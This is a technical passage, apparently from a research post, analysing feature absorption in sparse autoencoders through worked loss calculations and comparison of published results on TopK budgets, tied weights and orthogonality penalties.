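A budget of 2 lies between the two totals. The absorbed code fits within the budget and reconstructs every input. The separate code needs 0.14 more active latents per input than the budget allows, and each activation it loses adds a squared error of 1, so its expected squared error is 0.14 per input.

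Unlike an L0 penalty, this budget also rewards partial absorption. As soon as $\delta$ is above zero, the smallest activations in the batch are the parent latent's activations of $1 - \delta$ on inputs with the child. BatchTopK discards the smallest activations first, so these are the ones it drops. Each dropped activation adds an error of only $(1-\delta)^2$, and the expected error becomes

$$0.14\,(1 - \delta)^2 .$$

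This falls from 0.14 at the separate code to 0.035 at $\delta = 0.5$ and to zero at the absorbed code. The slope is steepest at the separate code, where an L0 penalty has zero slope. So although both methods control L0, gradient descent can push an autoencoder away from the separate code under BatchTopK with a tight budget, but not under an exact L0 penalty.

An ordinary TopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ would apply the limit to each input. Absorption would then free one of the two active latents for another feature whenever the child appeared with at least one of the ten other features, which happens on about 80% of the inputs with the child. The expected error is 0.62 for the separate code and 0.42 for the absorbed one. Both codes have some error because many inputs contain more features than either can represent with two latents.

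A step after training may also affect what users see. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the usual practice of replacing BatchTopK's batch rule with a single threshold for all latents. Gao and colleagues tried the same kind of replacement for TopK, so that the number of active latents could vary from one input to the next. If absorption is only partial, the parent latent still fires weakly on dogs, but a high enough threshold sets that activation to zero.

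### A generous budget, and one that is too small

With a budget of 2.14 or more, both codes reconstruct all twelve-feature inputs exactly, so BatchTopK no longer rewards absorption, but it doesn't reward the separate code either. If $k$ is large enough, training can settle on directions that match neither code. Suppose the running example has two latents and $k = 2$, so that both may fire on every input. Decoder vectors along $p - c/2$ and $p/2 + c$ then reconstruct every input exactly, with both latents active on every animal. These directions are the true ones rotated by about 27 degrees, and they give the same reconstruction error as the true ones.

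Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested incorrect L0 budgets in the setting with 50 correlated features, where an average of 11 were active per input. At an L0 of 11, their BatchTopK autoencoder recovered the features. At 18, it still learned many of them but mixed others. At 5, it mixed features in every latent, which improved reconstruction. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder they built from the true features with the same L0.

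Features can mix in this way even when none implies another. In a smaller test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five features, with an average of two active at a time, and started the autoencoder at the correct solution. At an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from that solution. The latents for the other features picked up a component of feature 0, which was positive when feature 0 was positively correlated with those features and negative when the correlation was negative. They regard this as a form of hedging, in which an autoencoder mixes correlated features because it lacks the resources to represent each one separately. Here the autoencoder has a latent for every feature but can't activate enough of them at once.

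They also prove that a budget below the true L0 makes the separate features suboptimal, and the worked example in their proof uses a parent and child. The parent is active alone on 40% of inputs and with the child on another 40%, and the child never appears alone. The autoencoder has two latents, uses the same vectors for encoding and decoding, and can activate only one latent per input. With the true features, its expected error is 0.4. If the parent latent mixes 0.6 of the parent with 0.4 of the child before rescaling, the error falls to 0.154.

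Absorption does better still, but the proof doesn't consider it because the proof holds the other latent fixed at the child's direction. Suppose one latent points along $p$ and the other along $p + c$, and only one latent can be active. On the parent alone, their pre-activations are 1 and 0.71, so the parent latent is active. On parent and child together, they are 1 and 1.41, so the merged latent is active. Both inputs are reconstructed with zero error. The parent latent has the same gap as in the absorbed code, although its encoder vector contains no negative share of the child, because it is turned off whenever the merged latent has a larger pre-activation.

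A more general theorem in the same paper covers any number of features. If latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is active but excluded by the budget, adding a little of feature $j$ to latent $i$ lowers the expected error. The error falls at a rate proportional to the average product of the two features' strengths on those inputs. This product is always positive because both features are active there, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say it turns negative for negatively correlated features, which would explain the negative mixing they observed. The theorem also predicts mixing between uncorrelated features that sometimes occur together, but their experiment found none. This may be because the theorem leaves out bias terms, which the trained autoencoders had.

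In these results, a budget that is too low does more damage than one that is too high. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to the correct 11, the autoencoder still learned the true features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong. They estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is about 200 to 250, and found that most published autoencoders have an L0 below 100. Their method is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the exact one. But if the estimate is roughly right, many TopK autoencoders in use have budgets small enough to reward absorption. A larger budget would remove that reward, though it wouldn't by itself favor the separate code.

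### Losing the children instead of the parent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact penalty above which absorption should occur, but it defines absorption differently, as the autoencoder representing only what a family of concepts shares. For example, a dictionary might keep a direction for "fruit" and lose those for apple, banana and pear. In the running example, by contrast, the dog latent survives and the animal latent fails to fire on dogs.

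Their planted family has a parent direction $v$ and $K$ residual directions $r_i$, one for what is peculiar to each child. All have length 1 and are perpendicular. Each child contributes $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of its peculiar part. If $k$ children are active, the input is

$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i\ \text{active}} r_i .$$

Here $k$ is the number of active children, not the budget of a TopK autoencoder. The parent never appears alone, and its strength grows with the number of active children, so an input with a dog and a cat contains "animal" at strength 2. This suits latents that write $u_i$, because two of them write $v$ twice. If "animal" had strength 1 on such an input, they would write too much of it.

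Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to encode an input under an L0 penalty. One latent per active child, each writing its $u_i$, gives no error and costs $\lambda k$. A single latent that writes $v$ with activation $k$ costs $\lambda$, but it loses all the peculiar parts, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda + \alpha^2 k < \lambda k, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lambda > \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1} .$$

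With one active child, using the parent latent alone never lowers the loss, because it doesn't reduce the number of active latents. With two active children, the threshold is $2\alpha^2$, and it approaches $\alpha^2$ as the number of active children grows.

The formula gives the threshold at which these two pure codes have the same loss, which isn't always where the best code changes. Zhang and colleagues show that no code combining the parent latent with latents for some of the residuals beats both pure codes, but another mixture can. For two active children and $\alpha = 1$, both pure codes have a loss of 4 at the threshold of $\lambda = 2$. Using only one of the two child latents, with an activation of 1.5, leaves an error of 1.5 and gives a total loss of 3.5.

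Their first test compared losses without training an autoencoder, so it can't confirm that training finds the code with the lower loss. They generated 20,000 inputs for each of 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$, and calculated which code had the lower loss on each input. They then found the penalty at which the code using the parent latent had the lower loss on half of the inputs with two or more active children. This penalty was within 5.3% of the prediction in all 30 cases. The prediction used the most common number of active children, so the result confirms that one typical value can stand in for the whole distribution.

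Trained TopK autoencoders give more relevant evidence. In 12 of the 16 combinations tested, the change occurred within one budget step of the prediction. The other four were all at $K = 16$, where the autoencoders kept a parent latent together with latents for the residuals. The match can only be approximate because a TopK autoencoder has a fixed budget and no $\lambda$.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test on a TopK autoencoder for the small model Pythia-160m. The test required a correlation of $-0.6$ or lower between the predicted threshold and a measure of absorption, but the result was $+0.41$. They traced much of this to an effect of family size on the measure, so they developed another measure and fixed its definition before applying it to new families of words. The new measure gave correlations of $-0.61$ and $-0.91$ in two layers.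 But it compares decoder directions, and the threshold still uses family size in place of the number of active children, so these results don't directly test the formula.

They are right that their theorem doesn't predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measured. They attribute those gaps to the dynamics of L1 training, but that explanation doesn't fit the arithmetic for L0 or the BatchTopK experiment, neither of which involves an L1 penalty.

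The two kinds of absorption fit on one scale of penalty strength. For an input with two active children and $\alpha = 1$, we add the separate code to the comparison, which has one latent for $v$ and one for each residual.

| Code | Active latents | Error | Cost at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Cost at $\lambda = 2$ | Cost at $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: parent latent and two residual latents | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 6 | 9 |
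| Two child latents that also write the parent | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 6 |
| Parent latent alone | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 4 | 5 |

The second code is what Chanin and colleagues call absorption, and it has a lower total loss than the separate code at any penalty above zero. The third is what Zhang and colleagues call absorption, and it has a lower total loss than the second only above $\lambda_c$. Lowering the penalty below $\lambda_c therefore brings back the child latents, but they still include the parent direction, so firing a separate parent latent with them still would not lower the loss.

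## When the child does not fix the parent exactly

In the running example, every dog contains exactly one unit of the "animal" direction, so one decoder vector can carry both features without error. Real concepts are probably less exact. Some animals may register more strongly than others, and some implications have exceptions, such as penguins for the rule that "bird" nearly always implies "can fly". Chanin and colleagues relaxed these two assumptions in separate runs, keeping the rest of the setup from their four-feature experiment. Both runs ended in partial absorption, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

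### A parent whose strength varies

In the first run, the parent's strength varied around 1 while the other features stayed at exactly 1. The child still never appeared without the parent. The trained latents gave these activations:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
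| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

The child latent's decoder vector combines the two directions in a fixed ratio, about 0.78 of $p$ to 1 of $c$. On a dog it therefore adds about 0.78 of the parent, however much the input contains. If the input contains more, the parent latent adds the difference, which is 0.22 in the second row and 0.12 in the third. In the last row the child latent adds slightly too much. The parent latent would need a negative activation to correct this, which a ReLU doesn't allow, so it stays at zero and the excess remains as reconstruction error.

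The $\delta$ family from the exact case describes this without any change to its encoder vectors. For a dog with parent strength $a$, the input is $ap + c$ and the parent latent's activation is

$$z_p = \max(a - \delta,\, 0).$$

The reconstruction is exact when $a \ge \delta$ and otherwise has a squared error of $(\delta - a)^2$. Complete absorption would set $\delta$ to 1 and overshoot on every dog with a parent strength below 1, which is about half of them. With a smaller $\delta$, the parent latent has to fire on more dogs, but only weakly. At full strength, the two activations in the table sum to 1.49, compared with 2 for the separate code and 1.41 for complete absorption. Chanin and colleagues give the same explanation in words, calling the parent latent's weak activation a "correction".

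We can also calculate where $\delta$ should settle. With decoder vectors of length 1, the expected loss on a dog is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\delta - a, 0)^2\big] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max(a - \delta, 0)\big] + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\Big),$$

and setting its slope to zero gives

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\delta - a, 0)\big] = \lambda\left(P(a > \delta) - \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}\right).$$

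The left side is the extra error from raising $\delta$ slightly, and the right side is the reduction in the L1 penalty. If the parent's strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the stated coefficient of 0.00003 gives a $\delta$ of 0.65. The measured value is 0.78, so the calculation is roughly right but somewhat low. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 50 only raises the predicted $\delta$ to 0.76, because very few dogs have a parent strength far below the average.

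The 0.1 given as a variance in the appendix is almost certainly a standard deviation. A variance of 0.1 would mean a standard deviation of 0.32, and $\delta$ would reach 0.78 only if $\lambda$ were about 0.64. A penalty that strong would pull the parent latent down to 0.68 on a plain animal of strength 1, but the table shows 1.00.

The child latent carries the amount of parent that nearly every dog contains, and the parent latent supplies the rest. If the parent's strength has a hard lower limit, absorption up to that limit causes no error, so any L1 penalty rewards it. When the child's strength $b$ also varies, the same holds with the ratio $a/b$ in place of $a$. For example, Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, draws every active feature's strength from between 1 and 2. The ratio is therefore at least one half, so a child latent can carry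 half a unit of parent per unit of child without overshooting.

How much the ratio varies in a language model is an open question. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a generator of planted-feature data, draws the two strengths independently by default. According to its documentation, this "may be unrealistic for many natural concepts", so it also offers an option that multiplies the child's strength by the parent's strength relative to the parent's average. The parent's variation then cancels out of the ratio, leaving only the child's own variation. If the child's own strength is nearly constant, one decoder vector fits every dog again and absorption can be almost complete, even though the parent's strength varies widely.

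### A child that sometimes appears alone

For the second run, Chanin and colleagues returned all strengths to exactly 1 but let the child appear without the parent in 5% of cases. The parent latent now kept most of its activation when both features were present:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
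| 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The drop from 1.00 to 0.67 gives $\delta = 0.33$. The last row is an input that the exact parent–child relation ruled out. On this input, the child latent wrongly adds some of the parent direction.

In the original $\delta$ family, the child latent adds $c + \delta p$ on such an input, for a squared error of $\delta^2$. Let $p_{01}$ be the share of inputs with the child alone and $p_{11}$, as before, the share with both. Compared with the separate code, the expected loss changes by

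$$-\lambda\, p_{11}\,\delta + p_{01}\,\delta^2 ,$$

which is lowest at

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\, p_{01}} ,$$

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The saving is proportional to $\delta$ and the error to $\delta^2$, so a little absorption always lowers the loss, however common the exceptions are. But the amount can be tiny. When the child has 19 appearances with the parent for each one without, as in this run, $\delta$ is $9.5\lambda$, and absorption becomes complete only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.105. With exact implication, any positive $\lambda$ was enough.

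The strength of the exceptions matters as well as their number. If the child has strength $s$ when it appears without its parent, the error is $s^2\delta^2$, and $p_{01}$ in the formula becomes $p_{01}s^2$. Exceptions at a fifth of full strength therefore count one twenty-fifth as much, so a concept that is only weakly active without its parent is, for this purpose, close to a true child.

Dorrell's optimality condition supports the same conclusion. For two perpendicular directions, it requires the child to exceed its own average activation over all inputs on at least one input without the parent. The separate code failed this condition because the child never appeared alone, but a child that sometimes reaches full strength alone meets it easily. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the separate code may still not be optimal when the condition is met. The condition also doesn't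 depend on how often the exceptions occur, whereas the formula allows more absorption when they are rare.

### The formula and the measured activations

The child latent's activation on the child alone also matches the geometry, as its activation on both features did. With a decoder vector of length 1 and $\delta = 0.33$, the best activation for reconstructing the child alone is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.33^2} \approx 0.95$, which is the latent's actual activation. To produce 0, 0.95 and 1.05 on the three inputs, the child latent needs a small positive weight on the parent and a negative bias. The $\delta$ family includes neither. Adding this weight and bias reduces the error on the child alone from 0.11 to 0.10.

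The formula doesn't match the measured amount of absorption. At the stated coefficient of 0.00003, it gives a $\delta$ of about 0.0003, less than a thousandth of the measured 0.33. The setup is somewhat unclear about what the 5% refers to, but that can't explain a gap this large. For the formula to give 0.33, the child would have to appear without its parent about once for every 22,000 times they appear together.

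The obvious explanation, a difference in how the code scales the loss, does not seem to account for the whole discrepancy. The proof by Chanin and colleagues sums the squared error over all 50 dimensions. If the training code averaged it instead, the penalty would count for 50 times as much, as if $\lambda$ were 0.0015, but that would still give only 0.014.

The run may have used a larger coefficient than the appendix implies, but the activations limit how large. At the optimum, an L1 penalty lowers the parent latent's activation on a plain animal by $\lambda/2$. The table lists that activation as 1.00, so $\lambda$ can't have been much above 0.01. The calculated values for both runs are as follows.

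| $\lambda$, relative to the summed squared error | $\delta$ with varying strength | $\delta$ with the child sometimes alone | Parent latent on a plain animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003, as stated | 0.65 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| 0.0015, if the code averages the error | 0.76 | 0.014 | 1.00 |
| 0.01, the most that the activations allow | 0.83 | 0.095 | 0.995 |
| 0.035, chosen to fit the second run | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
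| Measured | 0.78 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Correcting the formula for decoder length doesn't help. A $\delta$ of 0.33 would then need a $\lambda$ of about 0.04 instead of 0.035.

The formula explains why exceptions should reduce absorption but not eliminate it, but it underestimates how much absorption remains. Neither a different loss scale nor a larger coefficient corrects this underestimate while keeping the parent latent at 1.00.

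The remaining possibility is that training had not reached the optimum. Reducing $\delta$ below 0.33 would have lowered the stated loss. The error on inputs with the child alone adds about 0.00025 to the average loss, while the absorption reduces the L1 penalty by about 0.0000004, some six hundred times less.

Early training could produce such a $\delta$ without much help from the penalty. Before the parent latent has learned its direction, the child latent must reconstruct its inputs mostly alone. Leaving aside the two unrelated features, the average input containing the child is then $c + 0.95p$, so reconstruction error by itself pulls the child latent's decoder vector toward the absorbed code. Later training should undo this, as it presumably did in the run with independent features, where the child latent recovered its own direction. The correction would be slower here because only one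 in twenty of the child's appearances came without the parent, compared with three quarters in that run.

This is a guess, and there is a good objection to it. One hundred million training inputs would include about 250,000 with the child alone, which seems like plenty. The first experiment also reached complete absorption even though the total saving was less than one millionth per input, so either training responds to very small differences in loss or something else caused the absorption. If something else did, then absorption in trained autoencoders comes partly from the order in which latents learn, and not only from the penalty. A run started from the separate code would help distinguish these explanations, because the formula predicts that $\delta$ would stay close to zero there, whatever happens from a random start.

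### Weak activations are harder to find than missing ones

Counting complete gaps, where the parent is present but its latent is off, misses partial absorption. In the run with varying strength, the parent latent switches off only when the parent's strength falls to about 0.78, which happens on roughly 1.4% of dogs if the strengths are normally distributed. The count would therefore put absorption at 1.4%, although the child latent carries 78% of a typical parent on every dog. In the run with exceptions, the parent latent was on whenever the parent was present, so the count would be zero.

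Chanin and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their absorption metric for language models, which counts only cases where the main latents are fully off. They also describe a variant that allows weak activations up to a set share of the parent direction, but that share is hard to choose. When both features have strength 1, the parent latent supplies 22% of the parent direction in the first run and 67% in the second, so a limit of 25% would count the first as absorption but not the second. They prefer the strict version for judging whether a latent still works as a classifier, which is reasonable if the classifier only checks whether the latent is on. But an alarm set to trigger at half the latent's usual activation would miss nearly every dog in the first run.

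The parent latent's activation is also ambiguous on its own. In the first run, a value of 0.22 could come from a dog with a full unit of "animal" or from a different input with only a small amount of it. Telling these apart requires knowing whether the child latent is also on and how much of the parent direction it adds.

Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors might help detect absorption, though they note that such mismatches can have other causes. For the parent latent in the $\delta$ family, the cosine between the two vectors is $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. It falls to 0.71 under complete absorption and 0.79 at the first run's $\delta$. At the second run's $\delta$ it is still 0.95, even though a third of the parent direction has moved to the child latent.

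## Constraining the directions: tied weights and orthogonality penalties

In the absorbed code, neither latent's encoder vector matches its decoder vector. A *tied autoencoder* can't represent this code because it uses the same vector to encode and decode each latent. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a blog post by the group behind *A is for Absorption*, therefore proposed tying as a remedy. Tying works on the four planted features, but it did not stop features from mixing on a language model. A short calculation shows one way mixing can return despite tying.

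### One vector for detecting and writing

Suppose a tied latent with vector $d$ and no bias fires on animals that are not dogs ($p$) but stays off for dogs ($p + c$). Then $d \cdot p > 0$ and $d \cdot (p + c) \le 0$, so $d \cdot c \le -\,d \cdot p$. Whenever this latent adds some of $p$ to the reconstruction, it also subtracts at least as much of $c$. The reconstruction of every non-dog animal would then include a negative amount of "dog", which another latent would have to cancel.

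Using the absorbed code's decoder vectors for both encoding and decoding also fails. Tied latents along $p$ and $p + c$ both fire on a plain animal, with activations of 1 and 0.71, and reconstruct it as $1.5p + 0.5c$. They reconstruct a dog as $2p + c$. The error and the L1 penalty are both higher than for the separate code.

In the four-feature experiment, the tied autoencoder recovered all four features. A later experiment used ten features in nine dimensions, where the cosine similarity between any two features had a magnitude of about 0.1. An untied autoencoder absorbed the parent as before, and a tied one again recovered every feature. But the tied autoencoder's reconstruction error was no longer zero, because a tied latent also responds slightly to any other feature that overlaps with its own, and the encoder can't subtract that response.

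The post also partly explains the mismatch in the run where the child sometimes appeared alone. It gives the L1 coefficient for that run as 0.005, not 0.00003. The measured $\delta$ was 0.39, and raising the coefficient to 0.02 produced complete absorption. The formula for exceptions predicts $\delta$ values of 0.05 and 0.19 for the two runs, which are still too low, but by a factor of five to eight instead of a thousand.

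### Perpendicular but rotated

Besides blocking absorption, tying can push latents that fire together toward right angles. If two latents fire together and their vectors overlap, the reconstruction includes the shared part twice. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) prove that, for tied autoencoders with no biases and vectors of length 1, a small gradient step on an input with two active latents can't increase this overlap, to first order.

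The true features $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular, but so is every rotated copy of them:

$$d_1 = \cos\theta\; p - \sin\theta\; c, \qquad d_2 = \sin\theta\; p + \cos\theta\; c .$$

For any angle $\theta$ from 0 to 45 degrees, these two tied latents reconstruct both $p$ and $p + c$ exactly. With two latents and no biases, no other tied code does. We can compare their L1 costs with a calculation that is not in the posts or the paper. A plain animal gives activations of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. A dog gives $\cos\theta - \sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$, which sum to $2\cos\theta$. If a share $q$ of animals are dogs, the average cost per animal is

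$$(1 + q)\cos\theta + (1 - q)\sin\theta .$$

| Rotation $\theta$ | Cost on a plain animal | Cost on a dog | Expected cost, 20% of animals are dogs | Expected cost, 50% of animals are dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.300 | 0.375 |
| 15° | 1.22 | 1.93 | 0.342 | 0.395 |
| 30° | 1.37 | 1.73 | 0.360 | 0.387 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.354 | 0.354 |

The cost is always lowest at either 0 or 45 degrees. At 0 degrees, the code is the separate code, which costs $1 + q$ per animal. At 45 degrees, the latents are $(p - c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, and every animal costs $\sqrt{2}$. The rotated pair costs less when $q$ exceeds $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 41%. In the running example, where $q$ is 20%, the separate code costs less, at 0.30 compared with 0.35.

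The gap returns when the share $q$ of animals that are dogs exceeds 41%. The latent along $p - c$ fires on animals that are not dogs and is off for dogs, as in the absorbed code. The latent along $p + c$ fires on every animal, twice as strongly on dogs as on others, and adds the dog direction to the reconstruction each time. An L0 penalty has a similar effect above a threshold of 50%, because the separate code needs $1 + q$ active latents per animal and the rotated pair needs $2 - q$. Dogs were only 20% of animals in the four-feature experiment, so it couldn't have shown this failure.

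The loss rises from both ends toward the middle, so gradient descent could also get stuck at the worse end. In the running example, the loss peaks at about 34 degrees. Among exact codes, training that started beyond that angle would move to the rotated pair, even though the separate code has a lower loss.

Practical autoencoders usually have biases, which weaken the tendency of decoder vectors to be perpendicular. Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of autoencoder on Pythia-160M. In the tied ones without biases, pairs of latents that often fired strongly together had nearly perpendicular decoder vectors. With a bias, encoder vectors of variable length, or untied weights, the decoder vectors of some of these pairs still had a positive overlap.

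In the untied autoencoders, these overlapping pairs had a further property: one latent's encoder vector was nearly perpendicular to the other's decoder vector. The $\delta$ family has exactly this property, since

$$e_p \cdot d_c = (p - \delta c)\cdot(c + \delta p) = \delta - \delta = 0$$

at every degree of absorption. So absorption would produce the pattern they found, though other overlapping features would too, and Costa and Tolooshams say that their measure can't identify absorption by itself.

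### More latents than features, and fewer

The toy experiments so far had one latent per feature, which nobody can arrange for a real network. In a follow-up post, *Broken Latents*, the same group varied the number of latents.

The first experiment used an untied autoencoder with eight latents for four perpendicular features, each active independently on 20% of inputs. Ideally, four latents would match the features and four would never fire. Instead, two never fired, one duplicated another latent, and one represented features 0 and 1 together. When both features were present, only this combination latent fired.

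The L1 arithmetic is the same here, although there is no parent or child. A combination latent with the encoder vector $f_0 + f_1$ and a bias of $-1$ fires only when both features are present, and negative encoder weights turn the separate latents off, as in Till's example. This lowers the penalty by 0.59 on each of the 4% of inputs that contain both features, which reduces the total penalty by about 3%. A second combination latent for features 2 and 3 would have reduced it by the same amount again, so the training run didn't reach the lowest-penalty code.

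A tied autoencoder with eight latents learned the four features and left the other four latents unused. A tied latent along $f_0 + f_1$ would use the same vector to detect the combination and to write it, and the latents for $f_0$ and $f_1$ could not turn off. The tied autoencoder also recovered the features when feature 0 was the parent of features 1 and 2.

Tying the weights stopped working when the autoencoder had too few latents. The group planted 20 perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained autoencoders with five latents. Feature 0 was the strongest and rarest, with a strength of 20, and feature 19 was the weakest and most common, with a strength of 1 on 30% of inputs. These autoencoders should represent the five features whose absence adds most to the squared error, which here are features 4 to 8. When all features were independent, both tied and untied autoencoders learned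 exactly these five.

The group then made feature 12 the parent of features 5 and 7. Feature 12 is too weak to get a latent of its own. In the tied autoencoder, the latents for features 5 and 7 each took in part of feature 12 and a small negative amount of the other child feature. *Broken Latents* explains the negative parts as a correction for inputs that contain both children, where the two latents would otherwise add too much of the parent to the reconstruction.

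The negative parts also keep the latents perpendicular. If each latent contains one unit of its own feature, $b$ units of the parent and $-a$ units of the other child, their dot product is $b^2 - 2a$, which is zero when $a = b^2/2$. The five latents in the experiment were perpendicular to one another, so a penalty on similar decoder vectors would have had no effect. The mixing occurs because it lowers reconstruction error in a dictionary that is too small, so it is a case of hedging rather than absorption.

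The group ran this experiment to explain why the tied JumpReLU autoencoders they had trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed "absorption effects (or something similar)", for which they give no figures. They suspect the cause is that language models have more features than any autoencoder has latents. Children that make up more than half of their parent's appearances could have the same effect through the rotated pair, and the published results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

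Tying has another drawback in practice. Early sparse autoencoders had tied weights, but most researchers gave them up after Bricken and colleagues switched to untied ones. A commenter on *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* called untied weights "a weird hack" but said autoencoders lose a lot of sparsity on real problems without them. The post's author replied that if absorption produces the extra sparsity, losing it doesn't matter. That is fair for the sparsity that comes from absorption, but in a crowded space an untied encoder also reduces false activations from overlapping features, and losing that benefit makes the latents worse.

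### Penalizing weak activations

In the five-latent experiment, each feature had a fixed strength, so latents that matched one feature had a single peak in their activation histograms. The two mixed latents had four peaks each. The latent for feature 7 fired strongly when feature 7 was present and weakly when the parent was present without it, and each of these levels split in two depending on whether feature 5 was also present.

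*Broken Latents* turns this into a training loss. Each latent has a threshold, set at 0.7 times its largest activation over the last 50 batches. When the latent's activation is below this threshold, an extra loss term pushes its vector toward a right angle with the input. Training runs normally for the first 50 million inputs, phases in the threshold and the extra loss over the next 50 million, and continues to a total of 150 million.

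With this loss, the tied autoencoder recovered features 4 to 8 cleanly in the experiment where feature 12 was the parent. The loss would also penalize the rotated pair in the running example, because the latent along $p + c$ activates at 0.71 on plain animals, only half its maximum of 1.41 on dogs. The separate code has no weak activations. The loss can therefore tell the two perpendicular pairs apart, which a penalty on decoder similarity can't do.

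The result was worse when the parent was itself important. The group made feature 6, whose absence adds the most error, the parent of features 5 and 7. Without the extra loss, the tied autoencoder mixed these three features into two latents and used the freed latent for feature 3. With the extra loss, it had clean latents for features 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, but none for feature 6. The group suspects that the loss kept the latent for feature 3 from moving to feature 6. The same thing happened when they represented the 20 features in 19 dimensions.

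They have not gotten the method to work well on language models, where they suspect that the activation peaks overlap. They also note that the highest peak may not belong to the desired feature. Variation in a feature's strength would be enough to cause errors. A feature whose strength is spread evenly between 1 and 2 would fall below the threshold on 40% of its appearances, even in a latent that matched it perfectly. Features that lie on a circle, such as days of the week, would also produce extra peaks without any parent feature, since a latent for one day partly responds to neighboring days.

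### Pushing decoder vectors apart

We can also leave the encoder untied and penalize decoder vectors for pointing in similar directions. In the $\delta$ family with decoder vectors of length 1, the cosine between the parent's and child's decoder vectors is $\delta/\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which grows from 0 in the separate code to 0.71 in the absorbed one. A penalty on this cosine opposes the L1 penalty, and the cosine penalty's functional form determines how much absorption remains.

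With weight $\gamma$ on the squared cosine, the change in loss for small $\delta$ is about

$$-\lambda\, p_{11}\,\delta + \gamma\,\delta^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad \delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\gamma} .$$

This is the formula for a child that sometimes appears alone, with $\gamma$ in place of the share of exceptions. The squared penalty has zero slope when the cosine is zero, so a little absorption always lowers the total loss. If the penalty is instead $\gamma$ times the absolute value of the cosine, it rises at rate $\gamma$ from the start, while the L1 penalty falls at rate $\lambda p_{11}$. The separate code then has the lowest loss in the family whenever $\gamma$ is larger than $\lambda p_{11}$.

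Both penalties assume that the true features are perpendicular. Let $\rho$ be the true cosine between $p$ and $c$. The cosine penalty is then smallest at $\delta = -\rho$, where the child latent's decoder vector is $c - \rho p$. The table gives the $\delta$ with the lowest total loss for each kind of penalty.

| $\gamma$ as a multiple of $\lambda p_{11}$ | Squared, $\rho = 0$ | Absolute, $\rho = 0$ | Squared, $\rho = 0.5$ | Absolute, $\rho = 0.5$ |
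|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.34 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.46 | −0.50 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A negative $\delta$ is the reverse of absorption. The child latent is missing part of its proper direction, and the parent latent compensates by firing at $1 + \rho$ on dogs. Both latents still fire on the right inputs and the reconstruction is exact, so the distortion would be hard to notice. It matters most for editing, because switching off the "dog" latent would remove the wrong vector.

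No single $\gamma$ avoids this for every pair. For the squared penalty, the two forces balance at the separate code only when $\gamma = \lambda p_{11} / (2\rho(1 + \rho))$, a value that depends on how often the child occurs and how similar the two directions are. These numbers differ across the thousands of pairs in a dictionary.

### Orthogonality penalties in language models

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds a squared-cosine penalty to BatchTopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents. Each training step divides the latents at random into eight groups. The penalty is the squared cosine between each latent and its most similar neighbor in its group, averaged over the latents and weighted by 0.25. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the paper reports 65% less absorption than in conventional autoencoders. It also gives results for layer 20 of two models, and these include results for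 Matryoshka autoencoders, which must reconstruct the input from nested subsets of latents.

| Model | Autoencoder | Mean cosine with nearest neighbor | Absorption rate | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.811 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.327 | 0.148 | 0.769 |
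| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.762 |
| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 0.149 | 0.022 | 0.722 |

The orthogonality penalty cuts absorption by more than half and makes reconstruction slightly worse. But the Matryoshka autoencoders have much less absorption even though their decoder vectors are more similar, so low similarity can't be the only thing that reduces absorption.

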